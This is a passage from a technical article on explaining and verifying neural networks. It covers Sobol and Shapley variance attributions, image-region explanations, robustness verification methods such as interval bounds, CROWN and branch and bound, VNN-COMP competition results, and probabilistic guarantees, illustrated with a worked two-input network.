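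At (2, 1), x1 is involved in more than a third of the variance, but the delta method would assign all of it to x2 because the derivative with respect to x1 is zero there.

### Estimating the indices from paired runs

We could list all the cases in this example, but a real network has far too many, so we sample them. Sampling works because the variance of any quantity is half the average squared difference between two independent draws of it. To estimate the total index of x1, we run the network on a random input, redraw x1, keep the other inputs the same, and run it again. Over many such pairs, half the average squared difference between the two outputs estimates the variance that x1 causes when the other inputs stay fixed.

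In the example, changing x1 moves y by 0.5 if x2 is 0.5 and by 1.5 if x2 is 1.5, so the average squared change is 1.25. Half the redraws leave x1 unchanged, which reduces the average to 0.625. Halving that gives 0.3125, and dividing by 0.875 gives 0.357, as before.

The Jansen estimator applies this idea to all inputs at once. It starts with two independent tables of N random inputs, A and B. For each input i, it forms a table Cᵢ by copying A and replacing column i with the column from B. Matching rows of A and Cᵢ differ only in input i, so their outputs give the total index. Matching rows of B and Cᵢ share only input i, so half the average squared difference between their outputs estimates the variance left after fixing that input. Subtracting this from the total variance gives the first-order index. Running all the tables takes N(d + 2) network evaluations, where d is the number of inputs.

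Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, randomly varied the test functions, sample sizes and other benchmark settings. Only Jansen's formula and one other were among the most accurate both at ranking the inputs and at approximating the true indices. Jansen's formula can still give visibly wrong results when N is small. *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020) notes that an estimated total index can fall below the estimated first-order index, which is impossible for the true values.

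Miao and Matveev checked their Sobol ranking of the inputs to a diabetes classifier by retraining the classifier on fewer inputs. With only glucose, body mass index, age and insulin, its average test accuracy was about 80%, compared with 82.5% for all eight inputs. With the other four, it was about 69%. This supports the ranking only indirectly, because retraining shows which inputs carry information about diabetes, not which ones the original network used.

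The factor d + 2 is the main obstacle for large networks, though some methods avoid it. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) treats analog networks, whose hardware stores each parameter with some physical error. Making a parameter more precise takes energy, so designers want to know which few parameters are worth improving. The method estimates first-order indices from a single set of runs, without choosing the input values. It was tested on two networks, with about 10,000 and 200,000 uncertain parameters. It doesn't yet cover interactions, which are likely to be important in such networks, according to the paper.

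### Sharing out the interaction

First-order indices leave the interaction out and total indices count it more than once, so neither set need add up to 1. We used the Shapley value earlier to divide the output between x1 and x2, and we can also use it to divide the variance. The value of a group of inputs is then the variance we could explain by knowing them. If we learn x1 first, it explains 0.25 and x2 adds 0.625. If we learn x2 first, it explains 0.5625 and x1 adds 0.3125. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.281 for x1 and 0.594 for x2, or 0.321 and 0.679 of the total.

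When inputs are independent, each input's Shapley share is its main-effect variance plus an equal share of the variance from every interaction it takes part in. Art Owen proved this shortcut in 2014, and *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) restates it. The Shapley share therefore always lies between the first-order and the total index. Here each input gets its first-order index plus half of the 0.071 interaction.

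| Measure | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 0.286 | 0.643 | 0.929 |
| Total index | 0.357 | 0.714 | 1.071 |
| Shapley share | 0.321 | 0.679 | 1 |
| Delta method at (2, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley value is justified as the only division with four properties: the shares add up to the whole; inputs that contribute equally to every group get equal shares; an input that never adds anything gets nothing; and when two value functions are added, each input's shares add too. *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* introduced the name "Shapley effect" for the variance version. Shapley effects differ from SHAP, a popular attribution method that applies the same formula to a single prediction, and from the use of the formula to divide a prediction's uncertainty.

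A drawback of equal splitting is that an input's share depends on which other inputs are on the list. *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) gives an example in which sex interacts with education. Adding education to the explanatory variables lowers the Shapley value for sex by half the interaction but leaves its total index unchanged. Someone could therefore make sex look less important by adding a variable to the analysis. The total index seems safer for judging importance in such cases, even though the totals don't add up to 1.

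Shapley effects also take a lot of computation, because their definition involves every subset of the inputs. *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* proposes a sampling approximation. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (2025) gives a fast exact formula, but only for a class of statistical models built from separate main effects and interactions. Ordinary neural networks do not belong to this class.

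### How far derivatives can replace variances

A gradient map, also called a saliency map, colours each pixel of an image by the size of the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel. It takes little compute, but it can miss inputs that matter only under larger changes, as the gradient at (2, 1) misses x1. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients. On the worked network at (2, 1), independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.2 leaves the average derivative for x1 at about 0.0002, because x1 almost never falls below x2. With standard deviation 1, the average rises to 0.22. SmoothGrad can therefore detect the influence of x1, but only if the noise is wide enough to reach the kink.

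SmoothGrad also averages signed derivatives, so positive and negative slopes can cancel. For y = |x| with symmetric noise around 0, the average is 0 even though x completely determines y. The global measure that Kucherenko and Iooss prefer squares the derivatives before averaging them, which avoids this cancellation.

They also report a theorem that connects the squared derivatives with Sobol indices. For an independent input that is uniform over a range of width L, the total index is at most L²/π² times the average squared derivative, divided by the output variance. We can check this on the earlier case, where both inputs were uniform between 0 and 2 and the average squared derivatives were 0.5 for x1 and 2.5 for x2. The output variance is 0.889, so the bounds are 0.23 for x1 and 1.14 for x2. The exact total indices are 0.15 and 0.90. Only the bound for x1 is useful, since no index can exceed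 1.

The bound therefore works best for finding inputs that don't matter. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) notes that the bound can be too large to be useful, and that the inequality it relies on fails for some heavy-tailed inputs.

Derivatives can also rank the inputs in the wrong order. Take y = x1 + 0.01·sin(1000·x2), with both inputs uniform between 0 and 1. The average squared derivative is about 50 for x2 and 1 for x1, but x2 causes less than 0.1% of the variance because its steep slopes keep changing sign. Derivatives still take much less computation. According to Kucherenko and Iooss, computing all of them takes at most four to six runs per sample point, whereas the Jansen estimator needs d + 2 for d inputs.

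### Sobol indices for image regions

*Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) introduced the use of Sobol indices to explain single image classifications. A photograph's pixel values are fixed, so the method has to create input variation. It divides the picture into an 11 by 11 grid and draws a number m between 0 and 1 for each of the 121 regions. Every pixel in a region becomes m times its original value plus (1 − m) times a baseline value, such as black. The network then scores each masked picture, and the Jansen estimator turns the scores into a total index for every region. With N = 32, this takes 32 × 123 = 3,936 runs. The method needs only the network's outputs, so it also works on a network that a company offers through a web interface.

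Fel and colleagues tested the faithfulness of the maps on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks. They used Deletion, a form of the pixel-altering test described earlier that turns the highest-ranked pixels grey. A lower Deletion result is better because it means the network's score drops faster. The table includes RISE, an earlier method that averages random on-off masks, weighting each mask by the score it produces. RISE took 8,000 runs.

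| Method | ResNet50V2 | VGG16 | EfficientNet | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobol, total index | 0.121 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.107 |
| RISE | 0.127 | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.114 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.093 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.130 | 0.106 | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Gradient map | 0.174 | 0.134 | 0.105 | 0.125 |
| Random order | 0.235 | 0.168 | 0.124 | 0.137 |

The Sobol method beat RISE on every network with about half the runs, and 2,460 runs would have been enough for the same score on ResNet50V2. In this test, it was more accurate than the best methods with access to the network's internals on only one of four networks, although the abstract claims higher accuracy than those methods.

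Replacing the total index with the first-order index worsened the ResNet50V2 score from 0.121 to 0.170, which Fel and colleagues take as evidence that interactions between regions matter. The worse score may partly reflect estimation error. The first-order indices of 121 regions add up to at most 1, so they average less than 0.01, and the random error from 32 samples is probably larger than that. Total indices don't have the same problem, because a region with little effect produces only small differences between A and Cᵢ.

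The Pointing Game instead tests whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box that people drew around the object. On the Pascal VOC photographs, the Sobol method succeeded 87.7% of the time with VGG16 and 89.6% with ResNet50, compared with 86.9% and 86.4% for RISE. Always pointing at the centre of the picture scored 69.6%. On the harder COCO photographs, the Sobol method scored 54.6% and 57.3%. Each Sobol explanation took 6.4 seconds, compared with 13.2 for RISE and 0.03 for a gradient map. Fel and colleagues point out that the test rewards agreement with people, so it penalises a correct explanation when the network relied on pixels outside the box.

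A Sobol index has no sign, so a region that lowers the class score can rank as high as one that raises it. A variant of the method adds a sign by blanking out each region separately. The variant did better than the original on most Pointing Game comparisons, where pictures often contain several kinds of object, but worse on Deletion.

Later work kept the random masks and changed other parts of the method. In *Making Sense of Dependence*, Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022) replaced variance with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, a measure of statistical dependence. It compares the joint distribution of a region's mask and the output with the distribution expected if the two were independent. The method uses the same set of masked pictures for all regions, so it doesn't need the extra tables Cᵢ. They report explanations that are as faithful as the best earlier ones and up to eight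 times faster to compute. If the masks keep or remove each region with probability one half, the measure can also separate pairwise interactions from individual effects. *FACE* (2025) applies total Sobol indices to concepts (patterns extracted from the network's internal activity) instead of regions of the picture.

### When the inputs are correlated

The decomposition assumes that inputs are independent, but real inputs rarely are. In the diabetes data, one patient is 21 years old and another has had eight pregnancies. A program that draws age and pregnancies independently will eventually give the network an implausible patient, such as a 21-year-old with eight pregnancies.

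When inputs depend on each other, the indices may no longer divide the output's variance among them. Suppose that x1 = 0 always comes with x2 = 0.5, and x1 = 2 with x2 = 1.5. The output is then 0.5 or 3. Either input alone determines the output, so both first-order indices are 1. A total index is the share of variance left when every other input is known. Here, knowing one input leaves no variance for the other to explain, so both total indices are 0.

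Statisticians have generalised the decomposition to dependent inputs, but Owen and Prieur object that the generalisation requires a condition that even correlated Gaussian inputs violate, and that it can give an input negative importance. An input with no effect on the function would then rank above one that has an effect. They recommend the Shapley value, which exists whenever the output has finite variance, is never negative and still adds up to the total variance. In the example, it gives each input half, which is reasonable because either input could replace the other.

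The Shapley value can assign a share of the variance to an input that the function never uses. If the output is x1, and x2 is a Gaussian input whose correlation with x1 is ρ, then x2 receives a share of ρ²/2, which is 32% of the variance at a correlation of 0.8. This is defensible as a statement about information, because x2 does help to predict the output, but it is wrong as an explanation of how the network computes its output.

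*On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) instead uses causal relations between the inputs. In the paper's example of a relay race, runner B passes on a delay from runner A and adds some of her own, and only the added delay counts as B's intrinsic contribution. The method applies the variance calculation to the independent sources of variation behind each input, which restores the independence that Sobol indices need. It relies on the strong assumption that we know the causal graph of the inputs, that the graph has no cycles, and that no hidden variable influences several inputs at once.

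Sampling inputs independently is often better for explaining the network itself. It can generate patients who could not exist, but it correctly attributes none of the spread to inputs the network doesn't use. Sampling should follow the real correlations when the goal is to decide which measurement to improve.

### Masks and baselines

Random masks avoid the correlation problem because each region's m is drawn independently. Their drawback is that the variance now comes from masks the analyst invented.

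The choice of baseline can change the answer. Suppose we explain the approval at (2, 1) by either keeping each input or replacing it with its baseline value, with equal probability. If the baseline is (0, 0), the outputs are 2, 1, 0 and 0, and the total indices are 0.18 for x1 and 0.91 for x2. If the baseline is (0, 2), the outputs are 2, 1, 4 and 2, and both total indices are 0.53. If the baseline is (1, 1), the output is always 2, so there is no variance to divide.

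The results also depend on how much of the input the masks remove. Fel and colleagues tested their Sobol method on two language models using film reviews, deleting words instead of darkening pixels. Removing one word at a time gave better (lower) Deletion scores than the Sobol method on both models. On BERT, it scored 0.531, against 0.598 for the signed version of the Sobol method. They attribute this to their masks, which removed half of the words on average and often took out the critical ones. With masks that removed far fewer words, the score improved to 0.527.

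In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) reply that every attribution method depends on such choices, including what it means for an input to be absent. They cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They propose reporting the baseline and the distribution of perturbations with every attribution. This makes results comparable but doesn't determine which baseline to use.

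The objection is weaker when the variation is real. We can measure the distribution of a blood pressure monitor's errors, or how often applicants skip a field. Sobol indices calculated from those measurements show how much each input's real variation contributes to the spread of the output. Photographs usually have no such distribution to measure, so it is worth repeating the analysis with several baselines and trusting only the regions that rank high in all of them.

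## Can a changed decision be ruled out for every input in a region?

Sobol indices and Shapley shares describe how the output varies on average. To rule out a changed decision, we need a result that holds for every input in the perturbation region. Sampling can't establish this, because even if every sampled input is approved, an untested one could be refused. Verification methods calculate bounds on the output that hold for the whole region.

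Suppose both inputs of the worked network can move by up to 0.2 from (2, 1). The output then never falls below 1.6, so we always approve the application. But the simplest way to bound the output fails to prove this.

### The property to prove

Researchers call the property local robustness. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, define it for an input x and a radius ε. A classifier is locally robust at x if

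‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε implies that x′ gets the same class as x.

The double bars stand for a distance. Most verification work uses the L∞ distance, which is the largest change in any single input, so the perturbation region is a box. Our box contains every x1 from 1.8 to 2.2 and every x2 from 0.8 to 1.2.

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) treats the task as a minimisation. The margin is the amount by which an input keeps its decision, here y − 1.5. If the smallest margin in the region isn't negative, we approve every input in it. With several classes, the margin is the score of the original class minus the highest score among the others. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard in general, so fast methods calculate a lower bound on it. If that bound isn't negative, the minimum isn't either.

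A verification method is sound if it certifies a region only when the decision is the same throughout it. It is complete if, given enough time, it always produces either a certificate or a counterexample (an input in the region that changes the decision). A method that only calculates a lower bound can be sound but not complete. When the bound is too low to certify the region, there may be a counterexample, or the bound may just be loose.

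### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation replaces every number in the network with a lowest and a highest possible value, layer by layer:

1. For the lowest value of a weighted sum, take the lower end of each interval that has a positive weight and the upper end of each interval that has a negative weight. Make the opposite choices for the highest value.
2. Apply ReLU to both ends. This is valid because ReLU never decreases when its argument increases.

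In the worked network, x1 + x2 lies between 2.6 and 3.4, and x1 − x2 lies between 0.6 and 1.4. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. These ranges bound y between 2.6 − 1.4 = 1.2 and 3.4 − 0.6 = 2.8. Since 1.2 is below 1.5, we get no certificate.

But y can't be 1.2. In this box, h1 is 2.6 only at (1.8, 0.8) and h2 is 1.4 only at (2.2, 0.8), so no single input gives both values. The intervals give the range of each hidden unit but don't capture that h1 and h2 rise and fall together when x1 changes. Ignoring this makes the worst-case bounds on y too wide, just as leaving out the covariance earlier more than doubled the variance of y.

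Marzari and colleagues give an example of a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two ReLUs each. Its exact output range over their input region is −33 to 18.9, but interval bounds give −56 to 32.

The method takes about as much computation as two runs of the network. We can tighten its bounds by cutting the box into smaller ones. If we divide our box into five strips, each covering 0.08 of the range of x1, the lower bound rises to 1.52 in every strip and intervals alone certify the approval. Splitting the box is practical with two inputs but not with 3,072 colour values, because halving the range of each one would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

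### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation bounds the output by linear functions of the inputs, which preserves the connection between h1 and h2. The best-known version is CROWN, from 2018. To find a lower bound, it works as follows:

1. Find the lowest value l and the highest value u of each hidden unit's weighted sum z, for example with intervals.
2. Enclose each ReLU between two straight lines. If l is at least 0, both lines equal z, and if u is at most 0, both are zero. If l is negative and u is positive, the unit is unstable. Its upper line then runs from 0 at z = l to u at z = u, with slope u/(u − l), and its lower line is αz for some α between 0 and 1.
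3. Start from the formula for the output and work backwards. Replace each hidden unit by its lower line if its coefficient is positive and by its upper line if its coefficient is negative, then substitute the weighted sum for z. Continue until only the inputs remain.
4. Minimise the resulting linear function over the box. The minimum is its value at the centre minus ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients.

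Both hidden units of the worked network are stable in our box, so Step 3 gives y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2, and x1 cancels before we minimise. The lower bound is 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.6 and the upper bound is 2.4. Both are exact, and the approval is certified for every input in the box.

The relaxation loses precision only at unstable units. In the example from Marzari and colleagues, CROWN's formulas with α = 0 and interval bounds in step 1 give a lower bound of −42, compared with −56 from intervals alone and a true minimum of −33. A successor, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes α by gradient ascent. The best slope in this example raises the bound to −40.7.

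Most of the remaining error comes from step 1. With exact ranges for the hidden units, the lower bound would be −34.6 even with α = 0. Marzari and colleagues estimate these ranges by sampling, which tightens the bounds, but the result then holds only with a stated probability.

### Lipschitz bounds

A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs. If the margin at an input is m, the decision can't change within a distance of m/L from that input. The check therefore needs only L and one run of the network for each input.

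For the L∞ distance, L is the largest sum of absolute derivatives on any linear piece. The worked network has pieces with gradients (0, 2), (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (0, 0), so L is 2. The margin at (2, 1) is 0.5, so the certified radius is 0.5/2 = 0.25. No larger radius is possible, because we refuse the application as soon as x2 falls below 0.75 while x1 stays at 2.

A large network has too many linear pieces to list, so a common shortcut is to multiply the constants of its layers. Each layer of the worked network has an L∞ constant of 2, so the product is 4 and the certified radius shrinks to 0.125, which is too small for our box. For Euclidean distance, each layer has a constant of √2 and the product is 2. The certified region is then a disc of radius 0.25, which doesn't cover the box either, because the box's corners are 0.28 from the centre.

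In deep networks the product can be far above the true constant. Some researchers avoid this by designing layers whose constants are close to 1. Le and Cao's survey of certified robustness includes one such design, *LipNeXt* (2026) by Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, whose subtitle refers to billion-parameter models. Models of that size are far larger than the networks in the verification competitions described below, but the approach requires a network built for the purpose.

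### Branch and bound

Suppose now that x1 can move by 1.3 and x2 by 0.1. The lowest output is again 1.6, at (0.7, 0.9). But x1 − x2 now ranges from −0.4 to 2.4, so h2 is unstable, and linear relaxation gives a lower bound of only 1.43. We can settle the question by treating the two states of h2 separately:

- If x1 is at least x2, then h2 is x1 − x2 and y is 2·x2, which is at least 1.8.
- If x1 is less than x2, then h2 is 0 and y is x1 + x2, which is at least 1.6.

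Every input belongs to one of these cases, so the approval is certified. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, describe the general algorithm, which starts with a list containing only the original problem:

1. Take a problem from the list and bound its output.
2. If the bound rules out a changed decision, discard the problem. If the search finds a counterexample, stop and report it.
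3. Otherwise, choose a ReLU whose state is still open and add two problems to the list, one with the unit active and one with it inactive.
4. When the list is empty, issue the certificate.

This algorithm is complete for ReLU networks because, after enough splits, every ReLU has a fixed state, leaving a linear problem that a computer can solve exactly. But the number of cases can double with each unstable unit, so 100 unstable units could in principle require 2¹⁰⁰ cases. Elsaleh and colleagues note that verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which makes it unlikely that any method is always fast.

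The table gives the lower bound on y from each method. A certificate needs at least 1.5.

| Method | Both inputs within 0.2 | x1 within 1.3, x2 within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| Lipschitz constant 2 | 1.6 | −0.6 |
| Linear relaxation | 1.6 | 1.43 |
| Branch and bound | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| True minimum | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Most current verifiers combine linear relaxation with branch and bound, since tighter bounds mean fewer splits. β-CROWN includes the conditions that each split adds in its bound calculation, and it runs efficiently on graphics processors. Later work added cutting planes, extra linear conditions that exclude impossible combinations of ReLU states.

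Finding the largest safe radius takes a series of such proofs, raising the radius after a certificate and lowering it after a counterexample. Elsaleh and colleagues save work by storing the combinations of ReLU states that the verifier has ruled out, because a combination that is impossible in one region is also impossible in any smaller region inside it. They report speedups of up to 1.9 times on three tasks, including the search for sufficient explanations.

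### What verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020, compares verifiers on the same problems. Each problem consists of a network, an input region, a required output and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points and a wrong answer costs 150. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered that year and one withdrew. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of the next edition.

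| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked tools | 7 | 13 |
| Regular and extended benchmarks | 16 and 9 | 24 and 6 |
| Winner | α,β-CROWN | α,β-CROWN |
| Winner's regular score, out of the maximum | 1,567 of 1,600 | 2,344 of 2,400 |
| Proofs by the winner (regular) | 1,493 | 1,982 |
| Counterexamples by the winner (regular) | 1,082 | 1,182 |

The 2026 winner solved about 94% of the 3,373 regular problems. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 and had no wrong answers on record. Its developers at Stony Brook University wrote it over two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant.

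A deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple shows roughly how much branch and bound adds. It searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, almost as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs.

Some older problems can now be solved quickly. The ACAS Xu benchmark has 45 networks of 300 neurons each that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its 186 problems originally took between seconds and days each, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all of them with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

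The networks in the competition have from about 100 parameters to 138 million (VGG-16), but the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. One image generator has up to 68 million parameters, but only five of its inputs vary. The VGG-16 problems range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values, so a proof for one of them may cover very few of the ways a picture could change. On two CIFAR-100 image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and 3,072 varying inputs, the winner solved 80% of 200 problems, proving 127 and finding counterexamples for 33.

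The 94% doesn't measure how many ordinary networks we could verify. Participants vote on which benchmarks go into the regular track, and some networks are simplified for the purpose. The vision transformers, for example, have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and use batch normalisation instead of the usual layer normalisation. Other choices make the competition harder, such as removing CIFAR-100 images that basic CROWN can certify.

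### Certified accuracy and its cost

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust. It is much higher for networks trained for verification. One way to do this is to include the interval bounds in the training loss, so that the network learns weights that make the bounds tight.

Ladner and colleagues give results for six networks trained in this way, which the benchmark's proposer describes as state of the art. The α,β-CROWN verifier ran on 10,000 images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a radius of 2/255 means that every value may change by up to two steps.

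| Images and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

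Networks trained for a radius of 8/255 classify about 57% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with well over 90% for ordinary networks. For most uses, that loss of accuracy is too large to justify protection against changes people would barely notice. The loss is smaller at 2/255, where it might be acceptable if deliberate tampering is a serious threat.

Part of the gap between accuracy and certified accuracy comes from the verifier. The wide network at 2/255 has a lower certified accuracy than the narrower one, but the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of its images. If the wide network is robust on all of those, its certified accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the narrower network on the same assumption. We therefore can't tell which is more robust. The benchmark's proposer concludes that better training is of limited use if nobody can prove the resulting guarantees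 in a reasonable time.

### Variation between training runs

Le and Cao trained ten copies of a small four-layer network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a training run, such as the initial weights. They stopped each run once test accuracy reached 99.4%, then tried to certify 100 test images per network with α,β-CROWN.

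The accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At a radius of 0.007, the networks were certified on 54% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. On a second task, detecting frost in pictures of Mars, that standard deviation was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the radius. For comparison, the largest improvements in eleven papers on certified robustness ranged from 2 to 9.85 points, and none of those papers reported confidence intervals.

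Le and Cao object to training many networks and keeping the best, because this amounts to tuning on the test set and the advantage may not carry over to new images. They split the 100 images into two halves and compared how many each network certified in each half. The correlation was at least 0.97 for the digits but as low as 0.31 for the Mars pictures. Some of that drop could be due to chance, since each half had only 50 images.

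These results justify asking for confidence intervals, but they don't show that the eleven improvements aren't real. Le and Cao used ordinary training, without any bounds in the training objective, and networks trained for certification may vary less. The largest variation on the digits also occurred at a radius where about half of the images were certified on average, so a small difference in robustness can change whether many images are certified. A proof for one network and image remains valid however much other training runs vary.

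### Do the regions match real variation?

Real variation rarely has the shape of a small box around an input, though such a box is mathematically convenient. With the Gaussian noise from earlier, which has standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, both inputs of the worked network stay within 0.2 of their means only about 5% of the time. The certificate also doesn't cover applicants who skip a field, because their input of (0, 1) is far outside the box. That input leads to a refusal.

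Marzari and colleagues instead criticize worst-case verification for treating all violations alike. If altering one pixel changes the class, the whole region fails certification, even if that alteration would almost never occur by chance. This is a good reason to use probabilities when the variation is random noise, for which randomized smoothing offers its own guarantees. The criticism is less convincing for deliberate tampering, because an attacker looks for exactly that pixel.

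Verifiers can also check regions other than a box around the original input. One benchmark in the competition puts a generative model in front of a digit classifier, and the verifier treats the two networks as one. The generative model takes a digit and a few numbers that control how far the digit slants, so the box covers a range of slants instead of arbitrary pixel changes. Such a certificate is more relevant to real variation, but it covers only the distortions that the generative model can produce.

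Another benchmark covers small movements of a robot's camera, some as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. The lowest and highest values that each pixel takes during a movement define the box. Because the pixels change together as the camera moves, the box includes many pictures that no camera position could produce. The verifier may therefore fail to certify a network that is safe for every real movement.

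For the safeNLP text benchmark, researchers reword a sentence in several ways, turn each version into a list of 30 numbers, and take the smallest box that contains all the lists. A certificate for this box covers every version they generated, but another rewording with the same meaning could fall outside it.

### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Most proofs assume the network's calculations are exact, but computers round them. Le and Cao cite two papers on the consequences. Jia and Rinard (2021) developed an efficient way to find counterexamples to incorrect robustness claims. Manino and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark around rounding errors, and 3% of the verifiers' answers on it were wrong.

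Counterexamples have the same problem. Kaulen and colleagues found that some inputs changed the decision on one kind of hardware but not on another, so they scored the 2025 competition twice, once with an exact check and once with a tolerance of one millionth. Both scorings had the same winner, but fifth and sixth place switched.

Ladner and colleagues point out that a tolerance on the input region changes the problem, because a proof for the original region and a counterexample just outside it could both count as correct. In 2026 a counterexample's input had to satisfy the conditions exactly. If its output missed the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earned its points, but the organisers didn't use the counterexample against another tool's proof. They acknowledge that results very close to the threshold still depend on the software that runs the network.

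One remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the calculated range always contains the true one. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. A simpler precaution is to require the output to clear the threshold by some margin. In the worked network, a rounding error of one millionth is harmless at a radius of 0.2, where the lowest output is 1.6. At the maximum radius of 0.25, the lowest output is exactly at the threshold of 1.5, so the same error could turn an approval into a refusal.

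Verifiers can also give wrong answers because of how they are designed or bugs in their code. SobolBox searches for extreme outputs by sampling and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these results unsound. In 2025 SobolBox had 55 wrong answers under the exact check and 437 with the tolerance. Even α,β-CROWN had one wrong answer in 2026, although the organisers' count also includes missing or invalid counterexamples.

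Some benchmarks therefore contain problems with known answers, including networks with hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches are unlikely to find. In the longer term, the organisers want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

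## What can be guaranteed when the perturbation is random?

Random perturbations come up in two problems. In one, the noise is real, as in a sensor, and we want a guaranteed limit on the probability that it changes the decision. In the other, engineers add noise on purpose, because a majority vote over many noisy copies of an input can be certified against worst-case changes. Both depend on the probability that the network keeps its decision under the noise.

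### What a variance guarantees

Suppose both inputs of the worked network have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The output has mean 2 and variance 0.04, and we refuse the application if the output is below 1.5. The mean and variance alone don't determine how often that happens. An output that is 1.8 half of the time and 2.2 the other half has this mean and variance, and it never leads to a refusal. An output that is just below 1.5 about 14% of the time and 2.08 otherwise has the same mean and variance, but it leads to a refusal about 14% of the time.

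Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability that an output lies k or more from its mean to at most v/k², where v is the variance, whatever the output's distribution. A one-sided version, which counts only falls below the mean, gives v/(v + k²). Here k is 0.5, so the limit is 0.04/0.29, or 13.8%. The mean and variance alone can't give a tighter limit, because the second output above comes arbitrarily close to this one. The true probability of refusal is 0.6%, so the guarantee is valid but very loose. With the larger noise used earlier, where y had mean 1.89 and variance 0.91, the limit is 86% and the true probability is 34%.

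The inequality also needs the exact mean and variance, or proven bounds on them, which moment matching doesn't provide for most deeper networks. For the sine network, the unscented transform gives a variance of zero, and using that value in the inequality would wrongly rule out any variation in the output.

### From linear bounds to probabilities

A verifier can do better because it also uses the network's weights. Suppose x1 is uniform within 1.5 of 2, x2 is uniform within 0.1 of 1, and we refuse when x1 + x2 is below 1.5. The lowest output is 1.4, at (0.5, 0.9), so no worst-case certificate exists, but we refuse only 0.83% of the time.

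*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) starts from the linear lower bound on y that linear relaxation produces. Whenever the bound is at least 1.5, y is too, so the probability that the bound reaches 1.5 is a lower limit on the probability of approval. In the example, the bound is 0.1875·x1 + 1.8125·x2 − 0.4875. It reaches 1.5 for 83% of the inputs, so the probability of approval is at least 83%.

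The exact distribution of such a sum is hard to compute when there are many inputs. PROVEN then uses Hoeffding's inequality. If the errors are independent, symmetric and never larger than ε, the decision changes with a probability of at most

exp(−m² / (2ε²·Σa²)),

where m is the margin of the linear bound at the unperturbed input and Σa² is the sum of its squared coefficients. With only two inputs this is very loose, and a version for unequal ranges guarantees just 16% in the example. It works better with many inputs. The worst case requires every error to point in the harmful direction at once, whereas independent errors mostly cancel. With n equal coefficients, the worst-case shift grows with n but the typical shift only with √n.

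Weng and colleagues calculated the largest ε they could certify, averaged over ten images:

| Network | Worst case | With 99.99% probability | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.0316 | 0.0556 | 76% |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.0096 | 0.0129 | 34% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.0023 | 0.0026 | 16% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.0019 | 0.0021 | 11% |

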